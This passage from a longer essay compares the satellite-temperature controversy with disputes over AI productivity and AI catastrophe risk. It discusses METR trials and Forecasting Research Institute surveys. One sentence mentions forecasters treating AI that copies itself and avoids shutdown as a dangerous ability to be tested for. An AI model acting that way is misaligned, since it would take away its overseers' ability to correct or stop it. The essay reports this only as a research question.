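When the satellite and surface records disagreed, each side could defend its preferred record by blaming the disagreement on something else. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation, because predicting the result also requires assumptions about instruments and conditions. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to beliefs in general in 1951. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

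Suppose a hypothesis H predicts an observation only with the help of assumptions A₁, A₂ and A₃. If the observation fails to appear, all that follows is

not (H and A₁ and A₂ and A₃)

At least one of the four claims is false, but logic alone can't determine which. For the tropics, H was the hypothesis that moist air amplifies warming over decades as it does over months. The assumptions were that thermometers had measured the surface trend correctly (A₁), that UAH had processed the satellite data correctly (A₂), and that natural swings in the Pacific were too small to matter (A₃). Together, the four claims predicted that the troposphere would warm faster than the surface, but the UAH record showed the opposite. Douglass and Singer rejected H and also doubted A₁, Wentz and Schabel rejected A₂, and Po-Chedley later questioned A₃, all without making a logical mistake.

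NOAA scientist Seidel (2010) presented the choice to an audience as two questions: "Can we believe our observations?" and "Can we believe our models?" The answer to both could be yes if natural variability caused the gap.

### Judging an instrument by its result

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in 1985 that it can be circular to choose between conflicting measurements by testing which instrument works. A good instrument is one that gives the right result, but in a new field nobody knows the right result until they have a good instrument. Collins called this the experimenters' regress.

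*Persistent Evidential Discordance* (Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros, 2024) retells one of his main examples. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. He looked for tiny vibrations that occurred at the same moment in two heavy aluminium bars. By 1972 other laboratories were reporting that they had found none. Weber could answer that their detectors were not sensitive enough, and they could answer that his was picking up noise. Nobody knew how strong the waves should be, so neither side could prove that its detector worked.

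Scientists in the temperature dispute sometimes argued in this circular way. Christy and Spencer objected that Sherwood's corrected balloon data showed too much warming south of 30°N. Sherwood and Lanzante replied, in a letter quoted by RealClimate, that if showing the "wrong" amount of warming proved a record faulty, Christy and Spencer's own analysis "would have been discarded years ago". But the same criticism applied to anyone who preferred the RSS record because it matched the models.

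One of Weber's mistakes suggests a way out. He compared his readings with those from another university and found many vibrations that seemed simultaneous. It later turned out that the two laboratories had set their clocks to different time zones, so the readings he had matched were four hours apart. His critics could therefore show, without knowing whether gravitational waves existed, that his method found coincidences where there could be none. The orbital decay error was similar, because tracking data showed that the satellites had fallen, and this evidence did not depend on how the air temperature had changed.

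The satellite teams also had an advantage over Weber and his rivals, who had built separate detectors with different sensors, electronics and methods of analysis. Any of these could explain why the physicists' results differed. UAH and RSS worked from the same raw readings, so their disagreement had to come from the processing. They could compare their calculations step by step to find where the results diverged, as Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros recommend for conflicts of this kind.

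### Measurements that depend on models

In *A Vast Machine*, the historian Edwards (2010) argued that "without models, there are no data", in reply to the common view that a measurement should win when it disagrees with a model. By models he meant both simulations of the climate and the calculations that turn scattered readings into a global record. UAH, for example, needed a model of how oxygen emits microwaves before it could report any temperature.

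This means the simple rule can't be defended, but it doesn't make all models equally reliable. The geometry of a falling satellite is much better understood than the way thunderstorms carry heat. The two calculations can also fail independently, so we can still use one to test the other.

Edwards describes the many versions of the climate record as "shimmering" around a common trend. They keep changing as researchers find new errors, but they converge. This description fits the surface record well and the satellite record only partly, since all the satellite versions now show warming but still differ on how much.

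The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd applied similar ideas to the satellite dispute in *The role of 'complex' empiricism in the debates about satellite data* (2012), which contrasts "direct" and "complex" empiricism. Direct empiricists take measurements as a plain account of nature and reject a theory that doesn't fit them. Complex empiricists use theory, models and measurements to check one another. *The debates about satellite MSU data and climate models* (2010), a conference abstract, places Christy and Spencer in the first group because they treated balloon data as independent confirmation of their record. Most other analysts thought the balloon trends depended too much on the choice of station, the time of day and the instrument to settle anything.

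They therefore looked for other tests, including one that used the wind. Where temperature differs between latitudes, the wind changes with height by an amount that follows from basic physics. *Tropospheric temperature trends* (Thorne, Lanzante and colleagues, 2011), a history of the controversy, reports that Sherwood's group used this relationship to infer temperature trends from balloon wind measurements and found substantial warming in the upper tropical troposphere. Weather services work out the wind by tracking the balloon's position, so sunlight on the thermometer cannot affect the measurement. These services have also changed their wind instruments less often than their thermometers. But winds reveal only temperature differences between latitudes, so the method needs a reliable temperature trend somewhere to start from.

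Lloyd was right about the balloon data, which did contain a large error. But the label "direct empiricist" only partly fits Christy and Spencer, because they spent years correcting their own measurements and used a model of the atmosphere's radiation to do it. Complex empiricism also has a risk, because scientists who use a theory to help decide which measurements to trust can use it to dismiss the measurements that contradict it.

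### When several kinds of evidence conflict

Scientists often try to settle doubts about one instrument by using another. A result is called robust when several independent methods support it. Robustness is the usual answer to Collins, because different instruments are unlikely to share the same fault. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, accepted this but objected that the methods usually disagree, and that scientists then have no general procedure for weighing their results.

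His example was influenza. Doctors who had watched outbreaks believed the virus spread by close contact, while some virologists concluded from animal experiments and mathematical models that it could travel through the air. When British health officials had to choose masks for hospital staff, they appealed to the "balance of evidence" without explaining how they had weighed it.

The temperature dispute began with a similar disagreement about what to compare. In 1990 Spencer and Christy emphasized that their ten-year record had no trend. Thorne and colleagues note that the first IPCC report, published the same year, found "excellent agreement" between the satellite, balloon and surface data over the same ten years. The IPCC looked mainly at whether the records rose and fell together.

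Stegenga (2013), in *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence*, compared kinds of evidence to voters. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking can meet a few reasonable conditions at once, and Stegenga proved a similar result for combining evidence. Such a theorem is less of an obstacle when researchers can compare the strength of different kinds of evidence as well as the conclusions they support. The satellite teams could do this to some extent, because all their results were trends in degrees per decade, with estimated errors. Hey (2015), in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, defended robustness as an aim of research. On that view, a conflict is a reason to keep looking for its cause, which is how researchers found most of the errors in the temperature records.

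Agreement between methods can also mislead. Stegenga cites a disputed case in which several ways of preparing samples for the electron microscope all showed a structure that biologists now think the preparation created. The match between balloons and satellites in the 1990s was a false confirmation of this kind. It is also hard to know whether two methods are independent. The British balloon record HadRT was the first global one to correct for instrument changes, but its makers based the corrections on satellite data. They applied these corrections only at upper levels and only from 1979, but at those levels the record's agreement with the satellites was no longer an independent test.

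Thorne and colleagues concluded that the controversy arose mainly because people didn't know how uncertain the trends were. In 1990 there was only one satellite record, and people assumed it was right. As late as 1995 the IPCC described the record's errors as minimal, insignificant or already removed.

By 2011 there were several satellite and balloon records, and the spread among them showed how much the results depended on data processing. Thorne and colleagues found no reasonable evidence of a fundamental disagreement between these records and the models. They acknowledged the irony that larger uncertainties had made scientists more confident that the records and models were consistent. But wide error bars can also hide a real disagreement, and later tests using observed sea temperatures suggest that they did so in the tropics.

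### Did scientists stop when the data agreed with the theory?

A more serious charge than circular reasoning is that researchers may stop looking for errors once a record agrees with the theory. The record would then end up matching the theory even if every correction were sound.

Suppose the air is really warming by 0.10 °C per decade, but the theory predicts 0.20. The record contains four hidden errors, two that each lower the trend by 0.05 and two that each raise it by 0.05, so they cancel and the record correctly shows 0.10. Researchers who believe the theory find the two errors that lowered the trend, correct them, arrive at 0.20 and stop. Both corrections are valid, but the trend is now wrong because the two errors that raised it remain.

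To test the charge, it is therefore not enough to check that the errors were real. It also matters whether scientists corrected errors in both directions and whether they went on looking after the records agreed. The changes to UAH's lower-tropospheric record give a good test:

| Version | Change | Effect on global trend (°C per decade) | Evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (1994) | Drift of NOAA-11 | −0.03 | NOAA-11 warmed relative to its neighbours as its crossing time shifted |
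| C (1997) | Instrument heating over the year; drift of NOAA-7 | +0.03 | NOAA-12 differed from other satellites in a yearly cycle |
| D (1998) | Orbital decay | +0.10 | Tracking data and geometry |
| D (1998) | Instrument temperature and other changes | −0.07 | Thermometers in the calibration plates |
| 5.0 (2003) | More detailed daily cycle | +0.008 | Refinement of the method |
| 5.1 (2004) | Stricter selection of data | −0.004 | Refinement of the method |
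| 5.2 (2005) | Sign error in the drift correction | +0.035 | Geometry of the scan |
| 6.0 (2015) | New formula and choice of satellites | −0.026 | NOAA-14 and NOAA-15 disagreed, without proof of which was wrong |

Two further versions, in 2009 and 2010, left the trend unchanged. Four of the changes raised the trend, by a total of 0.173 °C per decade, and four lowered it, by 0.130. These totals are rough because each figure applies to a different period, but the researchers don't seem to have corrected errors in only one direction.

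For most of the large changes, the evidence of an error did not depend on what the trend ought to be. Scientists can measure a satellite's height, crossing time and calibration plate temperature without knowing whether the climate is warming. Anyone can check the sign error with algebra. Version 6.0 has the weakest support of this kind, because the choice between NOAA-14 and NOAA-15 was partly a judgement, and part of the change only reflects the slightly higher layer of air that the new formula measures.

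An independent fact can reveal an error without identifying its cause. In 1994 UAH correctly identified a false warming in the NOAA-11 data, but attributed all of it to the changing time of day of the satellite's measurements, when part came from the heating of the instrument. UAH's early method encouraged such mistakes because, when two satellites disagreed, the team decided which was right and adjusted the other to match. Christy and colleagues later called the resulting match good but "somewhat contrived". For version D they corrected each satellite for orbital decay and the changing time of day before comparing it with the others, though they still had to estimate the effect of instrument temperature from the comparisons. The estimated daily error in TLT fell only from 0.050 to 0.049 °C, and they explained that version C had looked precise partly because they had forced the satellites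 to agree.

The table also shows that it mattered which team was looking for errors. RSS scientists found the orbital decay and the sign error, and correcting these raised the trend by 0.135 °C per decade. UAH's other changes lowered it by a total of 0.092 °C per decade. Eight changes are too few to prove that either team favoured the errors it hoped to find, and UAH's version C raised the trend. If the teams were biased in this way, their biases ran in opposite directions, so each had a reason to look for errors that the other did not.

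The sign error shows what can happen without that scrutiny. UAH's faulty 1998 drift correction lowered the trend by about 0.03 °C per decade, which hid part of the increase that came from correcting for orbital decay. The new record matched the balloons, and the mistake went uncorrected for seven years. Gavin Schmidt wrote in 2005 that the match now seemed fortuitous. This is the behaviour the critic describes, except that the satisfying agreement was with balloon data rather than climate models.

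Scientists kept checking the satellite records after the main ones agreed. In January 2011 RSS released a version whose lower-tropospheric trend was within 0.003 °C per decade of UAH's. The two moved apart again when UAH lowered its trend in 2015 and RSS raised its trend from 0.136 to 0.184 °C per decade in 2017. In 2023 the makers of the STAR record, which had matched climate models best, published a revision that moved it sharply away from the models.

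The charge is harder to dismiss for the balloon data. According to Thorne and colleagues, correcting the balloon records systematically brought them closer to the models. That would happen if the raw data contained a false cooling, but it would also happen if analysts were more willing to accept corrections that added warming. One safeguard is to run a correction method on artificial data, where the true trend and the errors are known. British researchers automated the method behind HadAT, the successor to HadRT, to test it this way. They concluded that HadAT probably still showed too little warming, especially in the tropics. The test was fairer than comparing the result with a climate model's trend, but it was reliable only if the artificial errors resembled the real ones.

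### Why a specific prediction counts for more than a disagreement

A calculation with invented numbers shows how people who start with opposite suspicions can come to agree. It uses Bayes' rule, which sets out how new evidence should change a probability.

A surface record shows warming and a satellite record shows none. One observer trusts thermometers more and puts the chance of a hidden bias at 10 per cent for the surface record and 30 per cent for the satellite record. Another trusts satellites more and reverses the two figures. Both think a disagreement this large has a 50 per cent chance of appearing if either record is biased, but only a 5 per cent chance if neither is, because the ground and the air would then have to be warming differently.

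For the first observer, the possible explanations have these weights:

satellite record biased (surface biased or not): 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.150
only surface record biased: 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.035
neither biased: 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.0315

For the first observer, the chance that the satellite record is biased is its share of the total, 0.150 / 0.2165, or 69 per cent. The same calculation gives the second observer a 23 per cent chance that the satellite record is biased and a 69 per cent chance that the surface record is. The disagreement between the records has therefore mainly strengthened what each observer already suspected.

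Now someone works out that falling satellites would produce a false cooling concentrated in the years of solar maximum, and the data show that pattern. Suppose the pattern has a 60 per cent chance of appearing if the satellite record is biased, because the bias might have another cause, and a 3 per cent chance if it is not. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of a satellite bias by the ratio of the two:

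new odds = old odds × 0.60 / 0.03 = old odds × 20

| Chance that the satellite record is biased | Observer who trusts thermometers | Observer who trusts satellites |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 10% |
| After the disagreement | 69% | 23% |
| After the predicted pattern | 98% | 86% |

The disagreement multiplied the odds by about 5 for the first observer and 3 for the second. The pattern multiplied them by 20 for both, because it is hard to explain unless the satellite record is wrong.

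The calculation also shows how searching for errors can weaken the evidence. Suppose researchers had tried 20 unrelated patterns until one fitted. An unbiased record would have a 46 per cent chance (1 − 0.97²⁰) of matching at least one of them, and a biased record a 78 per cent chance, so a match would multiply the odds of bias by only 1.7. The second observer would then put the probability of bias at 34 per cent and could reasonably remain unconvinced.

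Wentz and Schabel had already seen the temperature record, so they were not predicting unseen data. But the tracking data fixed the timing of the effect and geometry fixed its size, so they had little freedom to adjust their explanation. Their result established that the record was biased, but it did not establish that the corrected trend was right.

### Conditions that recurred

Six conditions helped scientists to resolve these conflicts. Most of the conflicts that lasted longest lacked at least one of them:

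| Condition | Where it helped | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides measure the same quantity | Weighting balloon readings to match the satellite's layer of air | Holocene proxies that may record one season, compared with yearly averages in models |
| Rivals can get the raw data | RSS's reprocessing of the satellite readings | The early years of the hockey stick dispute |
| Competing teams | RSS's discovery of the sign error | Most of the 1990s, when only UAH kept a satellite record up to date |
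| Errors leave a checkable trace | Cooling concentrated at solar maximum | The choice between NOAA-14 and NOAA-15 |
| Time for new data | Argo floats and longer satellite records | The ten-year record of 1990 |
| A review that both sides will answer to | The 2006 joint assessment | The Energy Department's report of 2025 |

Access to raw data sometimes mattered more than access to code. Mears and Wentz had the same satellite readings as UAH and a published description of its method, and William Connolley of RealClimate inferred that they had found the sign error without seeing UAH's program. In the hockey stick dispute, McIntyre and McKitrick did need the program to find the centring bias.

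Several teams can make the same error if they rely on the same assumptions, as happened with the cold error of 1900 to 1930 that the sea surface records shared. More data reduces random noise but not a consistent bias. As Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros point out, two teams with different biases can keep collecting data indefinitely and still disagree. A new kind of measurement is more useful. Physicists finally detected gravitational waves in 2015 with LIGO, which worked on a different principle from Weber's bars. Thorne and colleagues asked for reference instruments accurate enough to calibrate the others. The newer satellites in stable orbits now do part of that job for the STAR record, but they cannot measure temperatures from before their launch.

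The official reviews did not discover the main errors. But preparing the 2006 assessment prompted several significant papers and made the rivals write down together what they agreed on and what remained open.

These conditions come from a few well-documented cases, most of them successes, so they may leave out something important. They are also not sufficient, since the dispute about the tropical troposphere remains unresolved despite open data, competing teams and more than 40 years of measurements.

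### The scientific question and the public argument

Collins observed that a controversy can end socially before anyone has settled the evidence. By 1975 most physicists had decided that Weber was wrong. Yet nobody had conclusively disproved his findings, and his critics had found fault with five of the six experiments that contradicted him. The physicists moved on to other methods, while Weber continued his work for another two decades.

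Scientists on both sides of the satellite dispute agreed by 2006 that the troposphere was warming, but the public argument went on. Thorne and colleagues expected in 2011 that it would continue, because some records still showed less warming in the air than at the surface, or less than the models simulated. Critics could stop claiming that the air was not warming and claim instead that it was warming more slowly than predicted. The new claim was better supported, at least in the tropics, and they could use it in much the same way in arguments about regulation.

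Corrections also spread more slowly than the claims they correct. RealClimate noted that Christy had cited the record with the sign error in Senate testimony questioning the quality of climate models. Scientists could replace version 5.1 with version 5.2 within months, but politicians who had heard the testimony had no comparable reason to revise their opinions, and few of them were following the literature on satellite drift.

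Some of the public argument was about the standard of proof. According to Edwards, opponents of climate policy in the 1990s promoted the idea that "sound science" meant incontrovertible proof from observations, without models. If every global temperature record depends on models of some kind, such proof is impossible, however good the measurements become.

Edwards also saw that outsiders who audit climate data can contribute to the science when researchers check and adopt their results. Researchers did this with McIntyre and McKitrick's criticism of the centring. They could not settle the argument over how much warming justifies cutting emissions this way, because the answer depends on people's values and what they are willing to pay as well as on the temperature.

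## Whether disputes about AI risk can be settled this way

Some disagreements about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) are about the present. For example, researchers can measure whether AI makes programmers faster today, and several teams have done so with conflicting results, much as the satellite teams did. More often, people disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe later this century. Nobody can measure that yet, and a catastrophe might leave no opportunity to correct a mistaken forecast.

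The two disputes are connected because AI that speeds up programming may also speed up the development of better AI, and some of the most alarming forecasts assume that it will. This is partly why METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do, studies programmers.

### Do programmers work faster with AI?

METR ran a randomized trial on this question between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced programmers, who completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects. They had worked on those projects for five years on average, and they chose the tasks themselves. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5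 and 3.7 models. The trial measured the change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The result was +19 per cent, with a confidence interval from +2 to +39 per cent, so the programmers were slower with AI.

They had expected AI to save time. Their forecasts implied that a task taking 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with it. After the trial they believed it had taken 80 minutes, but the measured figure was 119. Economists had predicted 61 minutes and machine-learning experts 62. All three groups were wrong that AI would help, so their agreement was as misleading as the early match between satellite and balloon measurements.

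The result needs careful interpretation because it comes from only 16 people. The tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, and the slowdown was 34 per cent before Becker and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, using forecasts the programmers had made before the coin flip. The programmers also reported their own hours, but they did so for each task, and screen recordings allowed a check.

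Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. These included the size of the projects, the programmers' familiarity with them and the AI's unreliable output. The programmers accepted less than 44 per cent of that output. The researchers warned that the result could be different with small new projects, unfamiliar code or better AI.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) had already combined three experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and another large company gave randomly selected programmers an AI autocomplete tool. Across 4,867 programmers, the tool increased the number of completed tasks by 26 per cent, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. Becker and colleagues reasonably objected to measuring output this way, because a programmer who splits one piece of work into two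 completes more tasks without doing more work. They prevented this in their own trial by fixing the tasks before random assignment.

### The disappearing comparison group

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI reduced working time by 18 per cent for the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial (confidence interval −38 to +9 per cent) and by 4 per cent for the new ones (−15 to +9 per cent). Both intervals included zero.

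METR called its data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that each take an hour, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 20 hours, or 20 per cent. If the programmer holds back 30 of the 40 tasks where AI helps, the 70 tasks left in the trial take 65 hours with AI instead of 70, a saving of about 7 per cent. The coin flip makes the comparison fair only for the tasks in the trial.

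METR published the data, so outsiders could test how large the problem might be. The overall speed-up in METR's data was about 6 per cent. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimated a speed-up of about 20 per cent using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect.

Just as satellite teams needed overlapping satellites to join their records, productivity researchers need some people to work without AI while others work with it, and that overlap is shrinking. METR's alternatives also have problems. In May, METR (2026) described surveys as cheap but flawed, mainly because people answer complicated numerical questions inaccurately. Data from ordinary use are plentiful, but the people who choose to use AI differ from those who don't.

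### One company's doubled output

The largest gains come from studies of ordinary use. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before merging it.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's programmers. They compared each programmer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed in the same months. The size of the effect depended heavily on the method:

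| Calculation | Pull requests per programmer, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Raw average, early 2025 to April 2026 | 2.09 times |
| Within programmers, at April 2026 levels of AI use | 1.72 times |
| The same, allowing for changes common to everyone each month | 1.46 times |
| Average effect, compared only with programmers not yet using AI (two methods) | 1.14 and 1.18 times |

Neither figure in the last row is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Both are averages over the whole period after adoption, so if the benefit grows with experience, they should be lower than estimates for April 2026. But even the simpler method gives an average of 1.22 times when it allows for monthly changes.

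The methods differ mainly in how they treat early 2026, when output rose across the whole company. The two stricter methods attribute most of that rise to the time period rather than to AI. He and colleagues think this understates AI's effect, and they chose 1.46 as their main estimate. The satellite teams faced the same kind of structural uncertainty.

He and colleagues also checked whether engineers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. Splitting would have made the median pull request smaller, but it grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Reverts, in which programmers undo an earlier change, did not become more common as a share of the total. But the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, so the revert figures are limited evidence that quality held up. The company paid for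 unlimited AI use, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

### From code to software that people use

More code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. So many people now use AI privately that there is no reliable group of non-users for comparison. The researchers instead compared each adopter with a similar programmer in the same week one year earlier. Other changes between the two years could affect the result, so they also applied the method to coding tools without AI and checked that adopters had not already been pulling ahead before adopting AI.

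Programmers who had adopted autocomplete and two later generations of AI agents produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as before. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but only 1.3 times as many finished releases. New apps became more common in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four.

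Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by bottlenecks. People still have to review the code and decide what to release. A simplified version of their model combines the code, X, with human effort, H, to give finished output, Y:

Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If code (X) and human effort (H) both start at 1 and code rises to 2.8 while human effort stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Unlimited code would raise it to at most 1.26. The equal weights of one half are an assumption for this example, but with other weights too, the scarcer input limits output when the two replace each other poorly.

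### How much of the conflict remains

| Study | What it measured | Estimated effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Time for tasks chosen in advance, early 2025 | 19% more time |
| METR's second trial | The same, from August 2025 | 18% less for returning programmers, 4% less for new ones |
| Cui and colleagues | Tasks completed, with autocomplete | 26% more |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests per programmer, to April 2026 | 46% more |
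| Demirer and colleagues | Commits and releases, 2022 to 2026 | 180% and 30% more |

Part of the apparent conflict comes from the units. Someone who takes 18 per cent less time per task finishes 22 per cent more tasks per hour (1/0.82 = 1.22). The studies also measured different stages of production, just as TLT and TMT measured different layers of air. Demirer and colleagues' results show that large and small estimates can both be right, because a programmer could write far more code but release only slightly more software.

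The type of project matters too. He and colleagues found a 44 per cent gain in code repositories created since 2022 but only a 12 per cent gain in older ones, which was not statistically significant. This fits Becker and colleagues' explanation that AI helped less in large, mature projects.

The role of experience is less clear. Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed programmers down more on tasks they knew well. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 programmers, which found that the gains went to experienced programmers. A study by He and colleagues found similar gains at most levels of seniority. These results may be compatible, because a senior programmer can be new to a project.

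Early-2025 AI could have slowed down those 16 programmers even if 2026 AI speeds up others. NOAA-14 and NOAA-15 measured the same atmosphere, so each new satellite added to a single record. But each new study of programmers measures a different generation of AI, so more years of data don't narrow the uncertainty about any one generation. He and colleagues tried to separate the effects of three new models, but when they tested an invented release date in a month without a new model, it seemed to have just as large an effect.

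Access to data is also uneven. METR published the data from both trials, but He and colleagues used the internal logs of a company they agreed not to name, and Demirer and colleagues combined public data with private records from Microsoft. Outsiders can't reprocess those records as RSS reprocessed UAH's. Even so, this dispute has most of what helped in the climate cases, including competing teams and errors that people can find by examining how the studies were designed.

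### Two forecasts of the same catastrophe

There is much less evidence for settling disputes about future catastrophe. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. They argued in writing and could earn money for persuading others.

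The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. The two groups differed most on AI, and few people changed their minds. The median expert gave a 12 per cent chance that, before 2100, AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, compared with about 2 per cent for the median superforecaster.

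Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially about distant events, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long term, and they overestimated how worried others were. Participants also mention more ordinary reasons, such as slow written exchanges and the amount of work, and about half the experts dropped out.

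Beliefs about very small risks are also difficult to measure. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. Experts and superforecasters may be less sensitive to the wording, but the institute had not tested this.

In April and May 2023 the institute tried a more intensive method and published the results in 2024. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks they read, wrote and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

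According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments. Misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

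The groups agreed on more than one would expect from these figures. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of some severe harm from AI within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. They disagreed mainly about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

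The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants expected the answer to close, on average, only about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points, though an unlikely answer could change minds much more.

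The sceptics' probability of 0.12 per cent corresponds to odds of about 0.0012, and the concerned group's 20 per cent to odds of 0.25. By Bayes' rule, to move a sceptic to the concerned group's position, evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. In the invented satellite example, the pattern at solar maximum multiplied the odds by 20. Evidence that strong would raise a sceptic's estimate to only about 2.3 per cent.

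### Does a good record settle it?

Forecasters can at least build a track record on questions that have been answered. By 2025, events had settled 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given the progress seen on four AI tests a probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. The two groups had given AI a 2.3 and 8.6 per cent chance, respectively, of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

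The experts therefore did better on the AI questions, which favours the more worried group. But across all 38 questions the groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple extrapolation of trends. The people who made the best short-term forecasts were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest. Being right about how fast AI improves also doesn't show that someone is right about whether it will kill people.

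The institute's newer panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), surveys 339 experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public, so it can track how opinions change, unlike a single tournament. One question uses a scale of technological importance on which credit cards are level 7, electricity level 8 and the rise of humans level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the level that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17.

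The most likely reason is that both groups had watched the same AI systems improve. In April the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. In early May, while the survey was still running, METR reported that a model had reached 3.1 hours. A regularly updated measure that both sides accept seems to do more to narrow disagreements between forecasters than eight weeks of argument.

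However, people can agree that AI is important and still disagree about the risk of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. The superforecasters were now the more pessimistic group, but the threshold in this question was far below extinction.

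Some of the panel's questions also lack an independent measurement. Its question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform nearly all professionals at nearly all non-physical work, will count as answered when more than half the panel agrees that AGI exists. A question in the 2022 tournament depended on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. The satellite teams disagreed about how to calculate a temperature, but the existence of temperature was not in dispute.

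Reporting the answers can also cause problems. According to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute reworded a finding that had given a 23 per cent chance of "rapid progress" after outsiders criticised it. The correction was small, but it shows that outsiders can check this kind of work when the questions are public.

### What two opposing camps could agree on

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and far surpasses people within a few years. That month, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did. Narayanan was also one of the many people who wrote the expert panel's report.

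In November 2025, members of the two camps published a joint statement of what they agreed on. They agreed that nobody had yet solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. They also agreed that AI should not control critical systems and that developers should be more open about what they are building. They accepted that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if it did arrive soon, but they still disagreed about whether it would arrive soon.

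The 2006 assessment of satellite temperatures was also a joint statement by rivals, but they wrote it after finding the errors behind most of the global gap. The two AI camps had made no comparable discovery. Their statement narrows the argument to how soon strong AGI will arrive and how fast it will spread, which is useful because events will partly settle both questions. Neither camp says in it what result would make them give up their view.

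### Bodies that resemble reviewers

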